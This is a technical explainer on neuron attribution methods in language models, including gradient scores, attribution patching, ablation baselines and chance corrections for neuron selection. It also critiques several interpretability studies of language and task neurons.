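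Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of three numbers and must choose between "is" and "are" as the next word. It subtracts twice the second number from the first and adds the third. The result is the score gap, and the model prefers "are" when the gap is positive. The gap is currently 0.6, which gives "are" a probability of 65% if these are the only two words. Two neurons in the last layer contribute to the stream:

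| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Added to the stream | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | (2, 1, 0) | (16, 8, 0) | 16 − 16 + 0 = 0 |
| F | 0.5 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |

Removing E leaves the gap at 0.6. Removing F lowers it to −0.4, so the probability of "are" falls to 40% and the model predicts "is" instead. Ranking by activation would put E first, with sixteen times F's score.

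In a real model, E would probably have some effect. Models rescale the stream before computing probabilities, so adding a large vector slightly changes every other contribution. Later layers may also respond to what an earlier neuron adds. A good score therefore has to account for everything between the neuron and the output.

### Activation times gradient

Let *M* be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of the correct next word. The gradient of *M* with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which *M* changes when the activation changes slightly. The simplest attribution score multiplies the two:

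$$\text{score}_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

This estimates how much *M* would fall if the activation were set to zero, assuming that *M* changes linearly with the activation. In the toy model, with the gap as *M*, the gradient is 0 for E and 2 for F, so the scores are 0 and 1. They match the true effects because the toy model is linear.

The arbitrary scale and sign of a gated neuron's activation don't affect the product, because the gradient changes to compensate.

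One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron in the model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) computed these scores for ten million prompts in Llama 3.1-8B, using the absolute value at the last token of each prompt. As a check, they took the 40 neurons with the highest average scores on arithmetic prompts, which included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that earlier work had linked to addition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used gradient-based attribution, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

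The straight-line assumption fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where *a* is the neuron's activation. At *a* = 6 the probability is 99.8%, and removing the neuron by setting *a* to 0 would lower it to 50%, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at *a* = 6, so activation times gradient estimates the drop as 0.015.

### Integrated gradients

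Integrated gradients reduces this error by measuring the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. With *m* steps, the score is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{a_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\text{activation}\,=\,k a_i/m}$$

For the neuron above, six steps give a score of 0.37 and twenty give 0.46. As the number of steps grows, the score approaches the exact effect of setting that neuron to zero.

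This calculation is unnecessary for a single neuron, since one extra forward pass with the neuron set to zero gives the exact answer. Researchers can save computation by scaling many neurons together, so that each backward pass gives gradients for all of them. Each neuron's score then depends on gradients taken while the others are also scaled down, so it may not equal the effect of removing that neuron alone. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the computation needed to scale attention heads separately at about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more, and these models have far more neurons than attention heads.

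Both scores compare a neuron's activation with zero, so a neuron that promotes the answer letter "B" can score highly on questions about any subject. Chen and colleagues correct for this by counting the questions on which each neuron scores highly. They multiply the neuron's integrated-gradients score by ln(N / (n + 1)), where N is the total number of questions and n is that count. With 100 questions, the multiplier is zero for a neuron that scores highly on 99 of them and about 3.9 for one that scores highly on only one. They then remove any common neurons that remain.

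One study compared selection methods in Llama-2-7B by changing the selected neurons' values and measuring how much the correct answer's probability changed. It divided the average change on related questions by the average change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means the effect was the same on both. For school subjects, the ratio was 1.0 both for neurons with high activations and for those selected by an adapted version of the original integrated-gradients method. The full method reached 4.4 when boosting neurons and 5.6 when suppressing them. For languages, the ratios when boosting were 1.1 for activation, 6.7 for the adapted method and 41.2 for the full method.

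Gradients alone were therefore not enough to isolate neurons for a school subject, and much of the improvement came from comparing questions with one another. The activation baseline selected highly active neurons without this comparison, so its poor results are weak evidence against selectivity scores such as LAPE.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching builds the comparison into the score. It uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the relevant respect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a prompt that gives Barcelona as a city and asks for its country, paired with the same prompt about Beijing. If *x* is the original input and *x*′ the alternative, the score is:

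$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

The score estimates the result of activation patching, which means running the model on *x* but giving the neuron the activation it has on *x*′. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for Barcelona and 0.5 for Beijing, and the gradient of the log probability of "Spain" is 0.2. The score is (0.5 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.5, which means patching this neuron would lower the log probability by an estimated 0.5.

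A neuron with an activation of 5 on both prompts scores zero, whatever its gradient. This removes neurons unrelated to the difference between the cities, but also any general neuron that is equally necessary for both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses attribution patching to select neurons for its 46 tasks, so it can miss neurons that are necessary for a task but have the same activation on the contrasting prompts.

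The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every neuron at every token, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. They recommend using the estimates to shortlist neurons and then patching those directly. Direct patching identifies shortlisted neurons whose effects were overestimated, but it doesn't find important neurons left off the shortlist.

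The list can omit an important neuron because its effect levels off, as above, or because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the scores with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values. They also found that cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so they consider plain attribution patching good enough for neurons when many pairs are used.

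### How accurate the estimates are

Results for other parts of a model look discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated and true effects of connections between components were weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In Zhang and Wang's tests, which were mostly on attention heads, the average error for the five most influential components varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

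Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the response of later layers, not to the component's own non-linear function. They correct for it by adding a second-order term. If patching changes a single neuron's activation by δ, the corrected estimate and their reliability score *R* are:

$$\Delta M \approx M'\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}M''\delta^2, \qquad R = \left|\frac{M''\delta}{2M'}\right|$$

Here *M*′ is the gradient and *M*″ is the rate at which the gradient changes. A score near 1 means the curvature could be as important as the estimate itself. For the levelling-off neuron above, *R* is about 3, a clear sign that the estimate may be unreliable. One correction raises the estimated loss only from 0.015 to 0.059, still far below 0.498, so a case like this needs several smaller steps.

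The estimates seem to work better for feed-forward neurons, as long as researchers use the value after the non-linear function. The correction reduced the error by 56–67% for values before the function but by only 2–7% for values after it. Zhang and Wang see this as a sign that values after the function have a nearly linear effect.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested linearity by shifting the activations of randomly chosen neurons in steps of 0.2, up to 10 in either direction, and recording the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between shift and probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. In Llama-2-7B, 97% of the sampled neurons were linear, compared with 95% in Llama 3.1-8B, 92% in Llama-2-70B and only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The relationship weakened with larger shifts and with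 more neurons shifted at once, although predicted and actual changes in probability still had a correlation of at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons and small shifts.

The slope of this line is the neuron empirical gradient. Computed gradients predicted its size well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but often had the opposite sign. The researchers' method, NeurGrad, corrects the sign by multiplying the computed gradient by the sign of the activation. This correction would make sense if the shifts changed the activation's magnitude, because increasing the magnitude of a negative activation lowers its value. Activation times gradient would then need no correction, because it already includes the activation's sign. The correction would be odd if the experiment simply added to each activation, because the gradient is by definition the slope for a small addition.

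NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds in Llama-2-7B, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients. The correlation comparison slightly favours NeurGrad because integrated gradients estimates the effect of removing a neuron, not the slope near its current activation.

Different gradient methods often agree about the most influential neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which modifies the rules for computing gradients, in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons in the final circuit in their top 35. Agreement can be much lower further down the ranking. Two ways of crediting neurons for effects that pass through later feed-forward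 layers shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024.

### Helpful and harmful neurons

Many methods keep only neurons that increase the probability of the correct answer. In Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga's sample, increasing a neuron's activation raised that probability for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the other half. The researchers also used the direction of each neuron's effect to build a classifier for tasks such as sentiment analysis, in which neurons vote on the answer. The classifier gives priority to neurons whose effect has a consistent direction across examples, since a neuron that raises the probability of the correct answer for one review and lowers it for the next provides little information about the task.

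*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* uses integrated gradients to separate good neurons from bad ones. The gradients are taken of *M*, the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three options, not to the whole vocabulary. A neuron that raises the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor therefore scores zero.

The method is also meant to exclude neurons that helped the model guess correctly. It presents each question with the options in three different orders and adds up the scores. A neuron that always promotes "A" gains points when "A" is correct and loses points when it isn't. Three orders can't put the correct answer in all four positions, so some letter bias can remain. The method then ranks neurons by their scores over five examples of the task, giving a score of zero to any neuron that looked helpful on one example and harmful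 on another.

The researchers double the activations of the helpful neurons and set the harmful ones to zero to improve the model's performance, and do the reverse to degrade it. They report that this controls LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2 better than earlier methods on four tasks, including sentiment classification and common-sense reasoning. However, they use only five examples to define a task.

### Ablation and the replacement value

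Ablation avoids linear estimates by changing the activations and rerunning the model, but the result depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a body of text, which removes the variation but keeps the constant part. Suppose a general neuron's activation is always between 3.9 and 4.1. Setting it to zero could badly disrupt later layers that were trained with its steady contribution, while setting it to 4 would change almost nothing. The model may depend on that contribution even though the activation carries almost no information about the text.

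Counterfactual replacement, the same operation as activation patching, replaces a neuron's value with its value on another input. Kramár and colleagues prefer it because zero and mean ablation can use activations "that are never actually realized". For example, a neuron with a value of 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, which never occurs. For a language neuron, a natural replacement is its average on other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) switches a model's output from one language to another by making this replacement for the original language's neurons and setting the new language's neurons to their average on that language.

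A value that is realistic for one neuron can be unrealistic in combination with the values of the others. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% with activations from random or generated text. They suggest that ablation both removes the neuron's information and adds noise that the rest of the model can't handle. A minimal pair should add less noise, since their replacement texts were unrelated to the original. Feed-forward neurons may also behave differently from attention neurons.

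### The random control and the damage matrix

A single random set of neurons may not be enough for a matched control. When Armstrong and colleagues masked a random set in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 36.0%, which they attribute to sampling variation. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five random sets, which is sensible because removing its grammar neurons lowers accuracy by at most about 3%.

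Matching only the number of neurons is also a fairly weak control. If the selected neurons are more active than average or come mostly from the last layers, they differ from neurons drawn at random from the whole model in more than their relation to the domain. A stricter control would match the neurons' layers and the typical size of their contributions.

A damage matrix extends the test to every domain. The researcher switches off one domain's neurons, measures the model on all domains, and repeats this for each set. For the effect on domain *d* of switching off the set *S* chosen for domain *c*, Armstrong and colleagues calculate:

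$$D_{c \to d} = \mathrm{NLL}_d(\text{without } S_c) - \mathrm{NLL}_d(\text{without random neurons})$$

NLL is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so a positive entry means the chosen neurons mattered more than random ones. If the sets are specific, the large values lie on the diagonal, where *c* and *d* are the same. A set of general neurons produces large values across its row.

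Armstrong and colleagues set 2% of Mistral 7B's neurons to zero for each of English, code, Spanish and Chinese. Removing one domain's neurons raised the error on that domain by an average of 3.37 nats and on the other domains by an average of 0.006. Removing the Chinese neurons, for example, raised the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats and on English by 0.013.

### Misleading ablation results

Greater damage to a model's predictions doesn't always mean that a researcher has removed more of what the model needs. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing them by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same. The median was 4.99 when they removed only these six neurons, but 3.15 when they removed all but four of the feed-forward neurons in the same layers, including the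 six. The four they kept are influential on a large share of prompts. Presumably some of the other neurons push the prediction the wrong way when the six aren't there to counter them.

A neuron can also have a role even when removing it does little damage. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the remaining five still promoted the right words. Later components can also compensate for a missing neuron. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, keeping the six and the four widely influential neurons while removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053, so the small group could account for most of those layers' effect on this prediction.

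On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that has lost all knowledge of a subject but can still answer in the right format should score about 25%. If its accuracy falls further below that than chance would explain, ablation has damaged something besides that knowledge. For instance, a model that gives a valid letter on only 10% of questions, and guesses on those, would score about 2.5%. If the model always picks the same letter, its score depends on how often that letter is correct. Researchers can check for these problems by reporting the share of valid answers and how often the model chooses each letter.

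### CRANE

Le and Li's *CRANE* applies attribution and ablation to language neurons. They argue that a neuron should count as specific to a language only if removing it harms the model's performance in that language more than in others, and that showing the neuron activates more for that language isn't enough.

Le and Li use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. They add up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, and collect these values over many texts in each language. They then select neurons by the kurtosis of the values:

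$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

*R* is the neuron's relevance for one text, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over texts in the language. The selected neurons have high kurtosis, relative to their layer, in the target language and low kurtosis in the other languages.

Kurtosis is a strange choice for finding neurons that matter for a language, because it is high when a few values are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest has the minimum possible value, 1. Dividing all of a neuron's relevance values by 1,000 doesn't change its kurtosis. The rule can therefore miss a neuron that matters in every Vietnamese sentence and select one that barely matters in any. However, Le and Li treat the selected neurons only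 as candidates and use ablation as the final test.

They ran that test on LLaMA2-7B in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, using one multiple-choice benchmark for each language. Setting LAPE's neurons to zero left English accuracy at 45.8%, lowered Chinese from 34.7% to 34.1% and raised Vietnamese from 37.2% to 38.3%. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy in the target languages by 1.2 to 3.3 points. These results are the main evidence for their claim that neurons that activate preferentially for a language are often not necessary for it.

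CRANE's own neurons did more damage, but not always to the intended language. Subtracting the damage from the random controls gives this matrix, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| Vietnamese | 9.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 |

Only the Vietnamese set damaged its own language the most, and it damaged English almost as much. The Chinese set damaged Chinese less than random neurons did.

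Le and Li summarise specificity with LangSpec-F1, the harmonic mean of two ratios. The first is the accuracy lost in the target language divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in another language. The second is the target-language loss divided by the original accuracy. They report that CRANE scores higher than the alternatives throughout, but its score for Chinese is 0.078, lower than the 0.153 for random neurons.

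The highest score, 0.475, is for Vietnamese, where accuracy falls from 37.2% to 22.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the fall is larger than losing Vietnamese alone should cause. On the benchmark's 900 questions, random guessing could produce 22.3%, but so could a damaged model that favours one answer letter. LangSpec-F1 counts the whole fall as evidence of specificity because its second ratio uses zero, not 25%, as the lowest meaningful score.

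A follow-up test on the chat version of the model gives better evidence. Removing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 40.7% to 28.7%, which is still above chance, while English fell by only 2.9 points and Chinese by 2.2. Le and Li report no random control for this test, but the difference between languages is much clearer than in the original model.

### In defence of activation scores

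Le and Li's results are a serious problem for LAPE in this model, but they don't show that activation scores in general fail to find necessary neurons. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons only by each domain's share of mean activation and still got the nearly diagonal damage matrix described above. They measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, used newer models, and excluded neurons that are strongly active in every domain. Any of these differences might explain why their neurons had such large effects.

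The choice of test matters because a model can answer with a letter without writing in the language. In Tang and colleagues' original experiments on LLaMA-2-70B, removing LAPE's Chinese neurons greatly reduced the quality of written answers. But the choice of test can't fully explain the conflict, because Le and Li also tested written answers. In the chat model, removing LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for Chinese only from 6.83 to 6.73 out of 10.

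Activation scores may also identify useful neurons, but they include many others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares LAPE with a method that uses the whole distribution of activations, including negative ones, and finds that neurons selected by both have the strongest effects on language. Combining activation scores can therefore improve the selection without using gradients.

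Another disadvantage of attribution is that its results depend on *M*. The neurons that most affect the choice of an answer letter may differ from those that most affect the next word of an essay, whereas an activation score can be computed without an answer. If the aim is to describe what kind of text a neuron responds to, a neuron can count as a Spanish neuron even if other neurons would compensate for its removal.

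Attribution also doesn't settle which languages have their own neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed language neurons selected by activation times gradient and found that only Chinese had reliably localised ones. With a different selection method, the difference between languages reversed. The only conclusion that held up was that most of the models have some localised neurons for some language.

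## Where to draw the line between categories

Activation and attribution scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to separate general neurons from domain-specific ones. Four kinds of cut-off are common, and many studies combine several.

| Cut-off | Example | Can it select no neurons? | What the researcher fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | a score at least twice as high in one domain as in any other | yes | how strong a preference must be |
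| Share of activity | more than 60% of a neuron's activity in one domain | yes | how strong a preference must be, given the number of domains |
| Top percentage | the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy | no | the number of neurons |
| Quota per layer | the most active 40% of neurons in each layer | no | the number of neurons in each layer |

Different rules can select very different numbers of neurons from the same model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied three rules to Llama 3.1-8B with seven languages. LAPE selected 4,587 language-specific neurons, a number set by its quota of 1% of the model's neurons. A revised entropy rule, which also favours neurons with a high activation probability, selected 1,814. The paper's own rule, which compares whole distributions of activations, selected 2,972 neurons specific to a single language.

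A quota per layer also fixes how the selected neurons are distributed across layers. Armstrong and colleagues ranked all the neurons in each model together and found that the Spanish and Chinese ones were concentrated in the last layers. If they had taken 2% from every layer, they would have selected about 287 neurons per layer in Mistral 7B and missed this pattern. A quota is less necessary when ranking neurons by shares than by raw magnitudes, because shares compare each neuron only with itself.

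### Neurons that pass by luck

A top-percentage rule returns neurons even when none of them is selective. Armstrong and colleagues compared four academic subject areas. None of the 939,008 neurons in their three models had more than 60% of its activity in one subject area, but taking the top 2% for each subject still produced four full sets of "subject neurons".

Even the paper's language sets consist mostly of neurons with weaker preferences. In Mistral 7B, about 3,850 neurons (0.84%) passed the paper's 60% threshold for a strong preference for English, code, Spanish or Chinese. The four top-2% sets together contain about 36,700 neurons, so roughly nine in ten of the selected neurons fell below that threshold. Removing the language sets did very specific damage, so the sets are useful, but this doesn't show that every neuron in them is a specialist.

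Neurons can also pass a cut-off by luck. If a neuron with no real preference has a 1% chance of passing, about 4,600 of Mistral's neurons could pass this way, as many as a top-1% rule selects.

A researcher can estimate how much chance affects selectivity scores by shuffling the domain labels. After scoring every neuron using the correct labels, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels ("English", "code" and so on) among the documents, keeping the number of documents per label the same, and recalculates the scores. Repeating this many times produces a *null distribution* of the scores expected by chance.

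Suppose 4,600 neurons have a share above 0.40 with the correct labels. If an average of 3,000 exceed 0.40 when the labels are shuffled, chance could account for about two-thirds of the selection. If the average is 50, chance could account for about 1%. The researcher can raise the cut-off until the expected proportion of neurons selected by chance is acceptably low, though this may leave none.

Shuffling whole documents instead of single tokens is important because tokens from the same document are similar. A single article about chess can make a neuron look selective for the domain that contains it. Shuffling tokens would spread the article over all the domains and make the null distribution too narrow.

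Such tests are routine in neighbouring fields. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, compares its accuracy and overlap measures with results from shuffled data instead of with zero, because neither measure can be negative and both are above zero even for unrelated variables. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) applies a related test to individual neurons, though in small networks, not a language model. It compares the percentage of neurons with specialisation scores of at least 0.7 or 0.9 in each trained network with the percentages in 5,000 randomisations of that network. No randomisation matched the trained network's percentage at either cut-off.

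A shuffled-label test can show that a neuron's activity varies with the labels, but not whether the cause is the language or another difference between the documents, such as genre.

### Shares and the number of domains

A share cut-off becomes stricter as the number of domains grows. Suppose a neuron has a mean magnitude of *x* in its most active domain and an average of *y* over the other *K* − 1 domains. Its share *s* for the most active domain, and the activity ratio needed to reach that share, are:

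$$s = \frac{x}{x + (K-1)y}, \qquad \frac{x}{y} = \frac{s(K-1)}{1-s}$$

With a cut-off of 0.60, the required ratio rises quickly:

| Number of domains | Share with no preference | Ratio needed for a share of 0.60 | Share of a neuron 4.5 times as active in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 13.5 | 0.33 |

Neuron D from the earlier example had a mean magnitude of 2.0 on code and 0.2 in each of three other domains, so its share for code was 0.77. If the researcher adds six more languages and D has a magnitude of 0.2 in each, its share falls to 0.53 and it no longer counts as a code neuron, although the neuron itself has not changed. Two studies that both use a threshold of 0.60 therefore apply the same standard only if they compare the same number of domains.

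Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem because they use four categories for both subjects and languages. In each of their three models, at least 99% of neurons had a largest subject share of 0.388 or less. By the formula, these neurons were at most 1.9 times as active on one subject area as on the average of the other three.

Averaging over the other categories can hide one on which the neuron is also highly active. For example, a neuron might have a magnitude of 6 on Spanish, 3.9 on Portuguese and 0.05 each on English and Chinese. Its share for Spanish is 0.60, and it is 4.5 times as active on Spanish as on the other languages on average. But it is only about 1.5 times as active on Spanish as on Portuguese, so "Spanish neuron" is a poor description.

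Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, instead compare each neuron's highest score with its second-highest, and say the neuron has a clear preference if the highest is at least twice the second. They studied six mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Their score measures the total size of a neuron's contributions to the residual stream, including the router's weighting and the length of the output vector.

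That rule would reject the Spanish neuron above, but it can accept neurons that a share rule would reject. Zhou and colleagues compare nine groups of text. If a neuron scores 2 on one group and 1 on each of the other eight, it passes their test with a share of only 0.20.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Overlap between sets of neurons also needs a baseline. Suppose a layer has *N* neurons and a researcher draws two random sets, each containing a fraction *p* of them. A neuron has a chance of *p*² of being in both, so the sets share about *p*²*N* neurons. Together they contain 2*pN* − *p*²*N* different neurons. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore approximately:

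$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Some papers instead divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set. The chance level is then just *p*.

| Fraction selected | Chance level, as a share of one set | Chance level, as Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A Jaccard overlap of 3% would be sixty times the chance level for two sets that each contain 0.1% of neurons, but only slightly above chance for sets of 5%. For sets of 40%, it would be far below chance.

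The Jaccard overlap between two sets of different sizes is always below 100%. Even if all 836 of LAPE's English neurons in LLaMA-2-70B were also in one of LAPE's sets of about 5,000 neurons, the overlap would be only 17%.

Overlap below chance isn't necessarily evidence of specialisation either. Armstrong and colleagues report that no two of their language sets had a Jaccard overlap above 0.3%, and describe the sets as essentially disjoint. But the chance level for two top-2% sets is 1%, and most pairs of subject sets were also far below it, at 0.16% or less. Only biomedicine and elementary science exceeded it, with 1.2% to 1.6%. The overlaps are low largely because neurons were ranked by share. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others. This keeps the sets apart whether the neurons' preferences are strong or weak, so the lack of overlap is weak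 evidence for dedicated neurons.

Concentration has the opposite effect. Suppose two sets each contain 2% of a model's neurons, all within the same tenth of its layers. Each set then fills 20% of those layers, and the overlap expected by chance is 11%, compared with 1% if both sets were spread evenly across all layers.

Zhou and colleagues correct for a similar concentration of selected neurons in particular experts. They choose the highest-scoring neurons in each layer separately for two halves of a domain's documents, then measure what share of one set is also in the other. The sets could overlap just because the router sends the same kind of text to the same experts. They therefore use a stricter baseline, which is the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were chosen from each expert at random. When they selected 6.25% of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap was 66%. The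 simple chance level is 6.25%, but the stricter baseline was 38%, so concentration in the same experts accounts for much of the agreement. The two halves also agree on which neurons matter within an expert, which accounts for the remaining 28 percentage points.

### SelectInfer's conflicting overlaps

Kabakibo and colleagues use overlap to argue that a model has both task-specific neurons and a general core that is active whatever the task. They ran 100 prompts each for question answering, summarisation and translation through Llama 3.2-3B. For each task, they selected the 40% of neurons in each layer with the largest absolute activations. The sets for any two tasks overlapped by 68% to 72%, and the sets for all three overlapped by about 60%.

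They then report an overlap of only 24% to 26% between tasks, again for the top 40%, as proof that each task activates its own neurons. The paper doesn't define "overlap" or explain why the two results differ. There are three obvious ways to read the lower one:

- If it is a Jaccard overlap, it equals the chance level of 25%. A neuron that is active in one task would be no more likely than any other to be active in the next, which contradicts the general core.
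- If it is a share of one set, it is well below the chance level of 40%, which contradicts the core even more strongly.
- If it is a share of all the neurons in the layer, the tasks share 60% to 65% of each set. That fits the general core, but then it is poor evidence for separate task-specific sets.

Perhaps the researchers removed the shared neurons before the second comparison, but they describe both sets only as the top 40%. The evidence for a general core is stronger, because 68% to 72% is well above chance whether it is a Jaccard overlap or the share of one set that also appears in the other. Some of this overlap may still come from the arbitrary scale of the activations, which can put the same neuron near the top for every task.

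A better test of task-specificity is whether two samples of the same task share more neurons than samples of different tasks. Kabakibo and colleagues find overlaps of 58.6% within question answering and 69.5% within summarisation, no higher than the 68% to 72% between tasks. But the comparison isn't fair, because the neuron sets compared within a task come from ten prompts each, those compared between tasks come from 100, and smaller samples give noisier sets. Zhou and colleagues use 64 documents for every set. At a 6.25% cut-off, their sets overlap by 58% to 74% within a group of texts and by 15% to 24% between groups.

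### A cut-off chosen for compression

The 40% in SelectInfer follows *CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system for making models run faster. To choose its "core neurons", *CoreInfer* takes a top fraction α of the neurons with positive activations for each token. It then keeps the fraction β of neurons that appear most often in these per-token selections across the sentence. In OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, perplexity rose by only 2% with α at 0.4, and by 3% with β at 0.25.

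CoreInfer defines α as a fraction of the positive activations. If 20% of a layer's neurons are active on a token, an α of 40% selects 8% of the layer. Kabakibo and colleagues apply 40% to all the neurons in a layer of a SwiGLU model, so the same percentage gives a much larger group.

A cut-off that works for compressing a model can be too loose for classifying its neurons. A compressed model that keeps some unnecessary neurons can still preserve the original's abilities and uses only slightly more memory and time, but it would be a mistake to label those neurons as belonging to a task.

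SelectInfer's practical results don't depend on whether its two categories are real. In the middle layers, it loads 70% of the feed-forward neurons and computes 40% for each prompt. On a device with 8 GB of memory, Llama 3.2-3B generated 9.85 tokens per second with SelectInfer, compared with 6.41 for a version with 4-bit weights. SelectInfer reduced peak memory from 6.88 GB to 5.97 GB, but the 4-bit version needed only 3.03 GB and was more accurate. On German-to-English translation, the 4-bit version had a BLEU score (similarity to reference translations, from 0 to 100) of 37.6, compared with 25.7 for SelectInfer. The claim that the two have comparable accuracy therefore overstates SelectInfer's accuracy for this model.

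The experiment with random neurons shows more clearly that activity helps to identify neurons worth keeping. With CoreInfer choosing which of the loaded neurons to compute, Llama 3.2-3B answered 11.6% of reading-comprehension questions exactly right when the researchers loaded the 70% of neurons chosen by activity, but only 0.26% when they loaded a random 70%. Qwen2.5-3B scored 35.7% and 29.7%, respectively.

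But this isn't evidence for task-specific neurons, because a random choice also discards about 30% of any neurons that every task needs, which might be enough to cause the failure. To test the two categories, the researchers could have compared their mixture of task-specific and general neurons with the top 70% from a single ranking over all tasks. They did vary the task-specific part from 25% to 35% of neurons, and accuracy stayed stable.

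### Different text, different labels

A neuron can pass every numerical test and still have the wrong label because the text used to test it was too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi's team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a unit most.

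The Quora sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear but misleading label.

The researchers examined 25 randomly chosen units. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they weren't imagining the patterns. But each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The collections occupied different regions of BERT's internal space, and nearby sentences tended to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in any direction were likely to share something, but what they shared depended on the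 collection.

These units were coordinates of the final vector that BERT uses to represent a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. Random directions in the same space produced patterns in 82% of lists, just as often as the coordinates did, so the coordinates were not special. Feed-forward neurons are more likely to have individual meanings because of the non-linear function, but the warning about text applies to them too.

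The study also points to a limitation of reading only top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the ten highest activations in pairs of collections, only 38% of the ranges overlapped. A top activation in one collection may therefore be ordinary in another. Ranking sentences from all the collections together would reveal this difference, which separate lists hide.

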